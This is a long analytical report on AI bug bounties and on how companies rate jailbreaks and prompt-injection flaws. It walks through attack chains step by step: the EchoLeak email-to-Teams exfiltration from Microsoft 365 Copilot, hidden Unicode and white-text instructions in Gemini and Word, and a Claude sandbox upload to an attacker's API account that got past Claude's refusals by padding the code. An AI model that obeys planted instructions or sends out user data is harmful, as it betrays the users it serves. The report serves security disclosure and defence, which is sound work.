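Both companies require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants can't reveal the test questions, and they need the company's consent to publish a jailbreak even after it has fixed the flaw. In its public bounty, by contrast, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks only to coordinate the timing. The stricter rule makes some sense for biological information, since a published jailbreak might work on another company's model. But it prevents outsiders from checking how demanding the questions are or why a jailbreak received a particular award.

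### Grading jailbreaks by what they unlock

In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline after a disagreement over a single jailbreak. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

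The controls lasted until 30 June. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because, in its own tests, weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but there was no agreed scale anyone could have used to dispute it.

Anthropic then opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that unlock cyber capabilities in Fable 5. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is also drafting a severity scale that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on these questions:

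- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker obtain it?

Staff add the scores to get a provisional severity level. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, staff stop and rate it CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else did would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

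This scale can be used to assess jailbreaks that have no victim yet. Google found it hard to judge the impact of what happens in a user's own session, but Anthropic's draft compares what the user can do before and after the jailbreak. Security researcher Chema Alonso welcomed the change in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (El lado del mal, 2026). He pointed out that many papers test a jailbreak only on collections of blocked prompts, which shows how often it works but not how much it helps an attacker.

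Staff can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a much greater risk. A researcher who shows how a jailbreak fits into a larger attack could therefore get a higher rating.

Anthropic's description of the scale does not include award amounts. If awards followed the scores, researchers could earn less for keeping a jailbreak confidential, because the scale includes a score for how easily attackers could obtain it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a bounty should not pay people less for keeping a dangerous technique private. Anthropic could leave that score out when it calculates awards.

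### 0DIN's price list

Mozilla's 0DIN takes a different approach and buys flaws in other companies' models. Its list includes models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as Microsoft's Copilot. 0DIN's *Program Scope* sets these prices:

| Type of flaw | Price |
|---|---|
| Revealing a model's parameters or architecture | $15,000 |
| Putting harmful or misleading material into data that a model reads or produces | $5,000 |
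| Escaping the sandbox in which a model runs code or tools | $2,500 |
| Bypassing a model's guardrails to get restricted content | $500 to $1,000 |
| Extracting a system prompt | $100 |

A researcher can therefore earn a reward from 0DIN for a narrow jailbreak that doesn't meet Anthropic's or OpenAI's standard for a universal one. At these prices, Anthropic's top award of $35,000 would buy 35 to 70 guardrail jailbreaks.

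0DIN limits the number of easy submissions by excluding some subjects for some models. For example, it does not accept jailbreaks of Claude that produce information about illicit substances, and for xAI's Grok models it also excludes copyright violations. It does not list those exclusions for GPT-5 or the Gemini models. 0DIN lists a $100 reward for a system prompt, but marks that category as not applicable for every model on its list.

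The $5,000 category is more relevant to prompt injection. The false summary at stage B of the mailbox example appears to fit 0DIN's description. Microsoft gives that outcome no severity rating, and Google probably pays nothing for it. 0DIN's one-line description does not specify how much harm the researcher must show, so its staff could still reject a single altered summary.

### Whether this makes jailbreaks countable

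One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks was that a model may have an infinite number of them. The companies that pay for jailbreaks have not disproved this. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. The bounties limit how many jailbreaks qualify or how much the company pays for each one.

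Restricting a bounty to biological threats helps staff judge the harm, because specialists can prepare the questions and check the answers. It does little to reduce the number of possible jailbreaks, since people can reword requests about biology as easily as any others. Requiring a jailbreak to work on every question is more effective. Most rewordings work on one question and fail on the next, so few people will find one that qualifies. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

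A price list makes the cost of each jailbreak predictable, but the number of jailbreaks is still almost unlimited. 0DIN could receive hundreds of variations on the same idea and would still have to decide which were new.

Anthropic's response to the Amazon report suggests a possible test for duplicate jailbreaks. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When a second jailbreak arrives, staff could try it against that classifier. If the classifier blocks it, the second jailbreak is probably a duplicate. If it still works, the company needs to fix it separately. The test would be less useful to 0DIN, which would need the model's developer to supply the updated safeguards.

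Under that test, a company would pay only for jailbreaks that its latest fix had failed to stop, however many others existed. But the fixes can also inconvenience users, as when Anthropic's new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocking images from unknown addresses inconveniences users much less, which is one reason a company might prefer to pay for reports about how data gets out.

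## EchoLeak: a full chain against Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that could send an employee's confidential data to a stranger's server. It began with an email from the stranger, which the employee did not have to open, and required no clicks. Aim Labs, the research group at the startup Aim Security, reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on 11 June. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated it Critical, its highest severity rating, according to Sophos' *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs*.

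The fullest account comes from Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Ravia headed Aim Labs at the time, and Aim sold protection against such attacks. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analysed the chain from public information but did not reproduce it, so their case study can't independently confirm Aim's account. But Microsoft accepted Aim's report and fixed the flaw, which supports the main claims.

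### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and gives the model whatever seems relevant. An outsider who can't query Copilot can still email an employee, and Copilot may later retrieve that email.

Microsoft used a classifier to detect planted instructions and keep them from reaching the model. It missed Aim's email, which read like ordinary business correspondence. Ravia thinks such classifiers are hard to train because injections can take many forms and there are few good collections of real examples.

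Copilot's search also had to retrieve the email. Copilot would have retrieved an email about a single subject only when the user asked about that subject, so Aim made the email relevant to many common workplace subjects. Aim found that Copilot then retrieved it for a variety of questions. Ravia gives no success rate, so we can't tell whether EchoLeak would have met the 50% threshold that OpenAI later set for attacks on its own products.

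The model read the email and followed the instructions in it. Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the victim, but one of the instructions was not to mention the email. Reddy and Gujral suggest labelling outside text so that the model treats it as untrusted, although such labels don't guarantee that it will.

The email then told the model to pick out the most sensitive information it had. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted outside text makes a model use trusted internal data without the user's consent. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects.

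According to Ravia, the attack could leak whatever was in the model's context, including the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker could not request a company file of their choice, so how much they got would have depended on what the victim was working on.

Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so to get the data out, the attacker had it write a web address that contained the stolen data. Microsoft's software removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing one. The attacker could therefore use a form it missed and receive the data if the user clicked the link, as at stage D of the mailbox example.

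To remove the need for a click, Aim had Copilot present the address as an image, which a browser tries to load automatically. Another safeguard, the content security policy on Copilot's web page, blocked the image. The policy lists the sites from which the browser may load images, and it did not include the attacker's server.

Aim looked for a permitted site that would pass the request on. It first found a way through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents, but this worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. It then found a Teams service that fetched outside addresses and didn't have this requirement. The browser contacted Teams, which was permitted, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the data in the address.

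This last fetch leaked the data. Until then, the attack had only altered an answer in the victim's own chat window, and the victim was entitled to see the data in it.

### What a report of one link would have been

Aim reported complete chains. The table below shows how Microsoft would probably have judged each link if a researcher had reported it alone. These outcomes are inferences from Microsoft's current severity classification and bounty rules, not actual decisions.

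| Link | What the researcher could show | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email reaches the model | The classifier missed a message | No severity |
| The model follows the email | Copilot gives an answer the user did not want | Content-related issue |
| The model picks out internal data | The user sees data they could already open | Content-related issue |
| The data goes into a web address | Some external links survive the filter | No severity, unless a click would send someone's data out |
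| The browser fetches the address | A Teams service fetches outside addresses on request | Possibly a conventional flaw in Teams, of uncertain severity |

Microsoft might have been more generous about the second link in January 2025, because its 2023 classification gave some weight to manipulated answers that other people saw. It is unclear exactly when that changed.

Unlike the others, the fourth and fifth steps in the chain are ordinary software flaws. A researcher could have demonstrated either one without a planted email, for example by asking Copilot for a link and seeing that the filter didn't remove it. But neither flaw does much harm alone, because something still has to put private data in the link or send a secret to the Teams service.

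#### Three versions of the theft

Aim's research produced three complete ways to get the data out, and Microsoft's rules would probably treat them differently.

The version with a link would be rated Important because the victim has to click. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) records that Microsoft gave this rating to a similar flaw in the same product, which also needed user interaction. The Teams version needed no click and was rated Critical, as was a later Copilot flaw that needed no interaction, listed in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025).

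The SharePoint version is harder to classify under the bounty rules. The victim didn't have to click anything in Copilot's answer but did have to accept a stranger's invitation beforehand, so Microsoft's staff could have applied the exclusion for attacks that need extensive or unlikely user actions. This version might therefore have earned a smaller reward than the link version, even though Aim had found a way past one more safeguard.

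Microsoft evidently doesn't count normal use of Copilot as user interaction. It recorded EchoLeak as needing none, even though the victim had to ask Copilot a question before it retrieved the email. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning email in the background, but in both Ravia's account and the case study, the retrieval follows a question from the user.

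### Why the flaw has two scores

Besides its own severity ratings, Microsoft uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that scores flaws from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a 9.3. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it a 7.5, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database.

Both scores assume that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, with little difficulty, no account and no help from the victim, and that the loss of confidential data would be serious. They differ on two points:

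| Question | Microsoft | National Vulnerability Database | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm extend beyond the vulnerable component? | Yes | No | 1.1 points |
| Can the attacker alter data? | To a limited extent | No | 0.7 points |

The last column comes from applying the CVSS formula to each change. Together they account for the whole difference of 1.8 points.

Microsoft's answer to the second question is surprising, since nothing in the published chain changes the victim's mail or files. The company may have counted Copilot's manipulated answer as altered data. Ravia goes further and describes a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, which overstates what Aim demonstrated, an attack that stole information.

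If the victim had needed to click and the rest of Microsoft's assessment had stayed the same, the CVSS score would have been 8.2. The click matters more on Microsoft's own severity scale, where it separates Important from Critical. Microsoft's bounty tables use that scale, so the disagreement over the CVSS score would not have affected an award.

#### Whether anyone used it

Microsoft told Goldman that the attack had not affected its customers. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that the company knew of no exploitation in the wild. Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack. More than a year later, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also reports no known exploitation.

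These statements probably all depend on Microsoft's own records. A victim would have had little reason to complain, because Copilot didn't mention the email and the failed image looked like an ordinary display error, as Reddy and Gujral point out. Microsoft could check more easily, since the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, but it has not published how it checked.

Reddy and Gujral describe earlier prompt injections as largely theoretical, with no confirmed real-world breaches. By that standard, EchoLeak was a working demonstration rather than a breach, and it was not the first against Microsoft 365 Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an earlier chain that stole email from the same product, and its author reported the full chain in February 2024. Willison (2025) regards EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found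 in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in that it did not require the victim to do anything unusual.

### Three months to find, five to fix

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. They found the flaw in January, so the work presumably began in autumn 2024. He didn't say how many people worked on it or how long they spent on each link in the chain.

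Microsoft reserved a CVE number for the flaw on 9 April and attempted a fix that month. In May it found more related security issues. Gruss said the fix took five months in total, which he considered very long for this kind of problem. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft completed the patch in May, which would make it about four months. Gruss may have been counting to the announcement in June.

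Microsoft did not repair the vulnerability quickly, even though the chain was complete. Gruss said it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the vulnerability to them. The chain's length may have added to the delay, because it depended on a classifier, a link filter, a browser policy and a service in another product. Aim published nothing until Microsoft had finished the repair.

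#### What the triager could check

Microsoft would have learned little if Aim had reported only that Copilot obeyed an instruction in an email. The company expected such emails and had built its classifier to catch them, so one that got past it would have been another example for training the classifier.

Under Microsoft's rules, severity depends on whether the victim is someone other than the attacker, what kind of data the victim would lose, and how much the victim has to do. The complete chain showed all three. Without it, a triager would have had to guess, and could reasonably have guessed that the link filter and the browser policy would stop any theft.

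A full chain is also easier to verify. An invented secret that reaches an outside server shows that data left the system, whereas a strange answer could have many causes. Staff can rerun the test after a repair.

Aim disclosed several chains to Microsoft. If it had reported only the final, most impressive one, Microsoft might have blocked the Teams service alone and left the SharePoint version and the clickable link working.

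#### No known bounty

Neither Ravia nor Goldman mentions a bounty, and it is unclear whether Aim could have received one. In December 2024, just before Aim's report, Microsoft's Copilot bounty required vulnerabilities to have a "direct and demonstrable impact" on customers' security. EchoLeak would easily have met that requirement, but the bounty was for the consumer assistant, which is a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Microsoft declined to pay for another data-theft chain later in 2025 because Microsoft 365 Copilot was outside the scope of its bounties.

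A Critical rating, then, does not guarantee payment. Aim also had publicity to gain from the work. It gave *Fortune* the story in advance, and its press release on Business Wire called EchoLeak the first AI vulnerability to receive a CVE from Microsoft that required no action by customers. A company that sells AI security can earn back three months of research through that publicity, but an independent researcher with no product to sell would have taken a much larger risk.

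### What Microsoft repaired

Microsoft has published few details of the fix. In its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, the company says that it has "fully mitigated" the vulnerability and that customers don't need to do anything. Microsoft also told Goldman that it was adding more layers of defence.

Reddy and Gujral describe two changes, at least one of them based on other people's reports. Copilot now strips incoming external content of embedded images and the kind of link that Aim used. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some situations.

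The first change makes it harder to get data out. The second prevents the injection from reaching the model, but it makes the assistant less useful. For example, an employee who asks Copilot to summarise a dispute with a supplier needs it to read the supplier's emails.

#### Closing the exit and stopping the injection

If Microsoft had blocked only the image request that carried data out, the same email could still have reached the model, and the model could still have followed its instructions and written the victim's data into the address of an image. The browser would have refused to load the image, so the attacker would have received nothing. The victim would have seen a strange answer with a broken image.

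In the mailbox example, this would reduce the attack from stage E to stage B. The flaw would go from Critical to a content-related issue with no severity, even though the model behaved exactly as before. A researcher who found that the old email still manipulated Copilot's answers would probably not earn a bounty from Microsoft.

Reddy and Gujral assess which defences would have worked against each part of the attack. They judge that four would have stopped the final zero-click theft: restricting web addresses, enforcing a strict browser policy, loading images through a controlled server, and requiring a person to approve the use of external content. By their assessment, neither separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt nor using only internal sources by default would have stopped it.

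This seems to favour blocking the routes by which data can leave, but the evidence is weak. The authors describe the assessment as theoretical and ran no experiments, although at one point they refer to results "in our tests". The assessment also fits poorly with their argument that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot kept unknown senders' email away from questions about internal projects. That separation would stop the email from reaching the model, so there would be nothing to send out.

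#### Later attacks on the same product

Other researchers kept finding ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. In August 2025, three months after the EchoLeak repair, Adam Logue reported an injection that used a clickable link in a diagram drawn by Copilot. Cyber Security News reported that Microsoft fixed it in September by removing such links from the diagrams. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another chain, also reported in 2025, that sent data out through a web page preview. Microsoft has since patched it.

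Logue reported his attack after the EchoLeak repair, and it still depended on Copilot following planted text. This is good evidence that the repair left the underlying weakness in place. Aim's original email may no longer have worked, though, because Microsoft could have improved its classifier enough to catch that email while missing others.

Microsoft disclosed another similar flaw in June 2026. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the flaw to command injection, but its short description doesn't explain how the data got out, so it is weaker evidence than Logue's attack.

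Gruss had told Goldman that agents needed either a new design that separates instructions from data, or ad hoc controls. Microsoft's repairs are mostly ad hoc controls, which block only the routes out for data that its engineers know about. A new feature can add another route. For example, Copilot's ability to draw diagrams was useful to customers but also gave Logue somewhere to put a link.

Data can also leave by routes that the safeguards that mattered in EchoLeak don't cover. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that also began with hidden instructions in an email. The agent visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data with the request. No policy in the victim's browser could have blocked that request, and the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own computers.

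## Reports that were refused or reclassified

Aim Labs showed Microsoft a complete data theft using EchoLeak, so staff did not have to guess what the attack could do to a victim. Companies have refused other reports, including at least one that also demonstrated a complete theft.

A report can be refused because the researcher showed no victim, because the rules do not count the harm the victim suffered, or because staff misread the report. A researcher who showed no victim can extend the attack to demonstrate one, and if staff misread the report, the researcher can ask for another review. A refusal based on the kind of harm is the hardest to answer, because more evidence of the same harm will not help.

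### Four Copilot findings and no second user

In January 2026, the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. According to TecnetOne's summary, he had used direct and indirect prompt injection (apparently counted as two findings) to reveal the system prompt, found a way around Copilot's limits on file types, and run commands in its isolated Linux environment.

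The file upload drew the most attention. Russell encoded a file of a forbidden type in Base64, which represents any file as letters, digits and a few symbols. Russell then uploaded the result as plain text and could rebuild the original file inside the session.

Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026). Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) carried a longer statement, in which Microsoft said a report might be out of scope because the attack crosses no security boundary, affects only the finder's own environment, or reveals low-privilege information that Microsoft does not consider a vulnerability. Microsoft did not say which reasons applied to which findings, but one can still ask whether each finding involved harm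 to another user.

| Finding | Did it harm another user? | What might have changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A typed prompt reveals the system prompt | No. The person typing sees Microsoft's text. | A password in the system prompt that gives access to someone's data |
| Planted text reveals the system prompt | Not by itself. The victim sees Microsoft's text. | Planted text that sends the victim's data to the attacker |
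| An encoded file gets past the upload filter | No. The user uploads a file to their own session. | A rebuilt file that damages the service or reaches another customer's data |
| Commands run in the isolated environment | No, as long as they stay inside it. | An escape from the environment, or another user's files inside it |

Indirect injection came closest to qualifying, because it can involve both an attacker and a victim. But the victim loses nothing when their own assistant shows them Microsoft's instructions. According to TecnetOne, OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, similarly holds that exposing a system prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. The risk depends on what the prompt contains and whether the developer relies on it to enforce security. Attackers can often work out the prompt's rules anyway by watching how the assistant responds.

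Russell's main answer was that Anthropic's Claude had rejected the same inputs, which he took as proof that the fault lay in Microsoft's checks and not in language models generally. This is a good reply to the claim that no company could have prevented the behaviour. But it doesn't address Microsoft's stated reasons, which were about the lack of harm, because a flaw that is easy to prevent may still be harmless.

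Microsoft did fix a flaw that let another company run commands in a Copilot sandbox. In April 2025, the Dutch company Eye Security found that it could run commands at system level in the Python environment of Copilot Enterprise, according to Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (2025). Microsoft may have treated this case differently because of the level of privilege. Copilot has a sandbox so that it can run code for its user, so running an ordinary command there is close to normal use, but taking control of the sandbox is not.

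A better comparison is Reprompt, a flaw that Microsoft patched on 13 January 2026, a week after the press reported Russell's dispute. Varonis Threat Labs had found that a link could open Copilot with a prompt already filled in. Copilot's safeguard blocked the first attempt to send data out, so the prompt included an instruction to perform every action twice, and the second attempt succeeded. HackingPassion reported that, after one click, the attacker could collect the victim's location, conversation history and a list of recently opened files.

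Varonis put its prompt in a link, so the prompt ran in someone else's account. If Varonis had used the same trick in its own session and reported only that it got past a safeguard, its finding would have looked much like Russell's. Russell's findings might also have been useful in a larger attack, but the published accounts describe none. Microsoft's refusal was consistent with its rules, given what Russell showed.

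### Invisible text in a calendar invitation

FireTail's report did involve a victim. Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company, used ASCII smuggling, which hides instructions in Unicode characters that most programs do not display but a language model can still read.

*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation whose title looks like an ordinary "Meeting" to the recipient but contains hidden text. When Gemini reads out the event, it also reads the hidden text, so the attacker can change what the assistant tells the victim. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* gives the example of sending people to malicious websites.

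According to BeyondMachines, FireTail reported the technique to Google on 18 September 2025. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reported that Google replied that the technique "can only result in social engineering", meaning that the attacker still has to trick a person into doing something. Google planned no fix. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* said this left users responsible for protecting themselves.

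This is stage B in the mailbox example. The attacker's text reached the model and the model followed it, but Gemini's answer sent no data out of the victim's account and changed nothing in it. FireTail's report came a few weeks before Google opened its new AI program, but would probably have earned nothing under either set of rules.

FireTail also found that Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the technique. The comparison is more useful here than in Russell's case because it suggests that Google could fix the problem by removing invisible characters before Gemini reads the text. A few of these characters have legitimate uses, such as in some flag emoji, but ordinary software can make exceptions for them.

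#### Whether deceiving someone is a security harm

The argument for Google's position is that a stranger could already lie to the victim. A stranger can write openly in an invitation that the meeting has moved to a malicious website, and nobody would call that a flaw in Google Calendar. The victim still has to believe the message and act on it. If Google paid for every false statement an attacker could get Gemini to repeat, it would also get duplicate reports, as it does with jailbreaks.

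However, having Gemini tell the lie helps the attacker because people trust an assistant with access to their calendar and email, and Markopoulos targeted that trust. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) gives an example from July 2025. The researcher Figueroa hid an instruction in an email, in white text on a white background. When the victim asked Gemini for a summary, Gemini added a warning that someone had compromised their Gmail password, with a phone number to call.

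A careful person who received that false warning directly from the attacker could check the sender and see that it came from a stranger. In the summary, the warning appears to come from Google's own assistant, and the original email contains no visible warning to compare it with.

Google already pays for phishing enablement, which also depends on tricking someone, so social engineering alone is not enough reason for it to refuse a report. The remaining differences are that the HTML an attacker plants stays on Google's site, where many people may see it, while a false summary may appear once to one person. These are stronger reasons to pay less for the summary than to pay nothing, since someone can lose their account after a single call to a false support line.

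Under a workable rule, Google could pay for attacks in which Gemini presents the attacker's words as its own and the victim cannot see where they came from. These attacks let the attacker pose as Gemini. The attacker gains little if Gemini only repeats a false claim that anyone can read in the email, so Google would not have to pay for every inaccurate summary. Engineers would also have something to change, such as how Gemini handles hidden text or whether it labels the source of a warning.

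#### False figures in the victim's own report

An attacker can deceive people without asking them to do anything. Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document that made Microsoft 365 Copilot halve every financial figure in a report it was drafting, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026). The instructions were in the document's text, and Word removes colour and font size before sending text to the model, so Copilot can read white text as easily as any other.

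Copilot also copied the instructions into the finished report in white, eight-point type. Måløy then used that report as a source for the next quarter's report. The original malicious document was no longer present, but Copilot halved the new figures and copied the instructions again. Each step happened only when someone started another draft or edit. An employee investigating the error would find an ordinary internal file in place of the outsider's document.

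This seems more like an unauthorised action than a content issue, because the user never agreed to halve the figures. It could still be called a content issue, since the user asked Copilot to write a report and got one with wrong numbers. But if a planted email made an assistant change the amount on a payment the user had requested, few people would say the user had authorised the new amount. One difference is that a user can still check a draft before sending it.

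Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026 and deployed two mitigations. The first blocked Måløy's original wording, and the second moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy said that modified instructions worked on its successor, GPT-5.6, and that he could still reproduce this type of attack when he published on 28 July, 144 days after his report. Despite the mitigations, there is no public sign that Microsoft counted the behaviour as a vulnerability. The Hacker News found no CVE number or separate Microsoft advisory for it.

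Microsoft can recognise a vulnerability even when no data leaks. Its 2026 entry "Microsoft Copilot Tampering Vulnerability" records a high impact on data integrity and none on confidentiality. The flaw may not have involved planted text, but the entry shows that Microsoft can classify a Copilot flaw by what an attacker alters. Someone in Måløy's position might argue for a severity rating on the same basis.

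Companies have also used this kind of manipulation for profit. In February 2026, Microsoft described businesses that put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking a button sent the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the business as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026).

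This is the false memory at stage C of the mailbox example. Microsoft treated it as an attack and deployed mitigations, partly because biased advice about health or money can harm people who do not know it has been influenced. EchoLeak, by contrast, was rated Critical but had no known victims. A company that ranks attacks by what they could steal may therefore give the lowest priority to the ones people are using. That ranking may be reasonable, since a stolen mailbox is worse than a biased product recommendation, but the real use of these attacks weakens the claim that manipulated answers are only a theoretical harm.

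### Stolen files closed as a model-safety issue

Johann Rehberger's report to Anthropic involved both a victim and a harm that security teams recognise. As he explains in *Claude Pirate* on Embrace The Red, Claude had recently become able to make network requests from the sandbox where it runs code. By default, it could contact only a short list of sites. Most of these supply software packages, but the list also included Anthropic's API, which programs use to communicate with Claude.

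Rehberger realised that an attacker could have an account there too. The attack worked as follows:

1. The victim asks Claude to summarise a document in which the attacker has planted instructions.
2. Claude finds the victim's most recent conversation and saves it as a file in the sandbox.
3. Claude runs a few lines of code that upload the file to Anthropic's storage service, using the attacker's access key instead of the victim's.
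4. The file appears in the attacker's account.

The attacker could take several files of up to 30 MB each. The network restriction did not prevent this because the data went to Anthropic, which Claude was allowed to contact, but into the wrong customer's account.

The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, before he started recording. Claude then repeatedly refused the instructions, and the visible access key seemed to make refusal especially likely. Encoding the key did not reliably prevent refusals. Rehberger got past them by surrounding the malicious code with harmless code, such as a line that printed a greeting. He gives no success rate for the final version, but he recorded a complete demonstration.

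Rehberger reported the attack through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as "explicitly out of scope", saying it considered the matter a model-safety issue. Rehberger disagreed. He argued that it was a security issue because the default network settings allowed an adversary to steal private data, whereas safety concerns accidents.

A triager could easily have made this mistake by reading only the first step of the attack, in which a document got Claude to misbehave. Anthropic's policy at the time excluded adversarial testing of its models. Its documentation also warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to outsiders, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected, so a triager who recognised the warning might have seen no reason to read further.

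But the flaw in the network settings did not depend on the prompt. Staff could have confirmed it by running the upload code in one account with a key from another. If the file arrived, the sandbox allowed data to cross between customers. Rehberger's proposed fix was also a change to ordinary software: Anthropic could let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Claude might still follow planted instructions, but this upload would then fail.

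On 30 October, Rehberger updated his post to say Anthropic had confirmed that data exfiltration flaws like his were in scope and that it should not have closed his report. Anthropic blamed a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic contacted him after he published, and eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* links the reversal to the public discussion. The timing makes that plausible, although someone at Anthropic could have noticed the error independently. Anthropic's public program did not yet pay for reports, so the dispute was about whether the company would treat the flaw as a security problem.

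Anthropic accepted Rehberger's report and may have fixed the product he tested, but it left a very similar opening in another. On 14 January 2026, 81 days after the report, Willison described an attack by PromptArmor on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can read a user's files. Cowork also restricted network access to a list of approved sites, which included Anthropic's API. PromptArmor supplied an attacker's API key and had the agent upload the files.

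### Missing evidence and misread evidence

An earlier dispute between Rehberger and Microsoft had a similar outcome for a different reason. According to Embrace The Red, he sent Microsoft parts of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2024 and the full chain in February. Microsoft had first rated the problem as low severity. It reconsidered after he demonstrated that the chain could steal sensitive data, including one-time login codes, and it patched the flaw by July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*.

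Microsoft changed its low first rating because it had new evidence. That rating may have been too cautious, but it is better explained by an incomplete report, as staff had not yet seen the whole theft. Anthropic received the complete attack at the start and later reached a different conclusion about the same facts, so its refusal was a triage error.

A second demonstration or a more careful triager would not have settled FireTail's dispute, because the demonstration would have shown the same harm and the triager would have applied the same rules. Google understood what the invisible text did and did not dispute that it could deceive someone. The outcome would have changed only if FireTail had found a way to make Gemini leak data or change an account, which would have been a different attack, or if Google had changed what it counts as harm.

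These causes can overlap. A triager may be right that an indirect injection revealing only a system prompt shows no harm to a victim, but wrong to assume that the same injection could not steal mail. Microsoft's statement about Russell's reports is so broad that it is hard to rule out this mistake for each finding. A company could reduce such disputes by saying what a report lacks when it closes the case. Researchers would know what to try next if they were told "Show that another account's data reaches you" instead of "model safety", which indicates only that they wrote to the wrong team.

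### The refusals nobody hears about

Companies do not normally announce the reports they refuse, so these become public only when a researcher publishes them. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often companies make mistakes.

Researchers probably publish a refusal more often when they feel sure the company was wrong. Suppose companies refuse 1,000 reports, 50 of them wrongly. If researchers publish half of the wrongful refusals and a tenth of the justified ones, the public would see 25 wrongful refusals and 95 justified ones. About 21% of published refusals would be wrongful, compared with 5% of all refusals.

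The public record could also understate how often companies get these decisions wrong. If a company corrects a mistake after a private appeal, the researcher has nothing left to complain about, and the mistake may never become public. Researchers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement, as participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak bounties must, may be unable to publish a refusal. Others may not want to annoy a company whose bounties they depend on.

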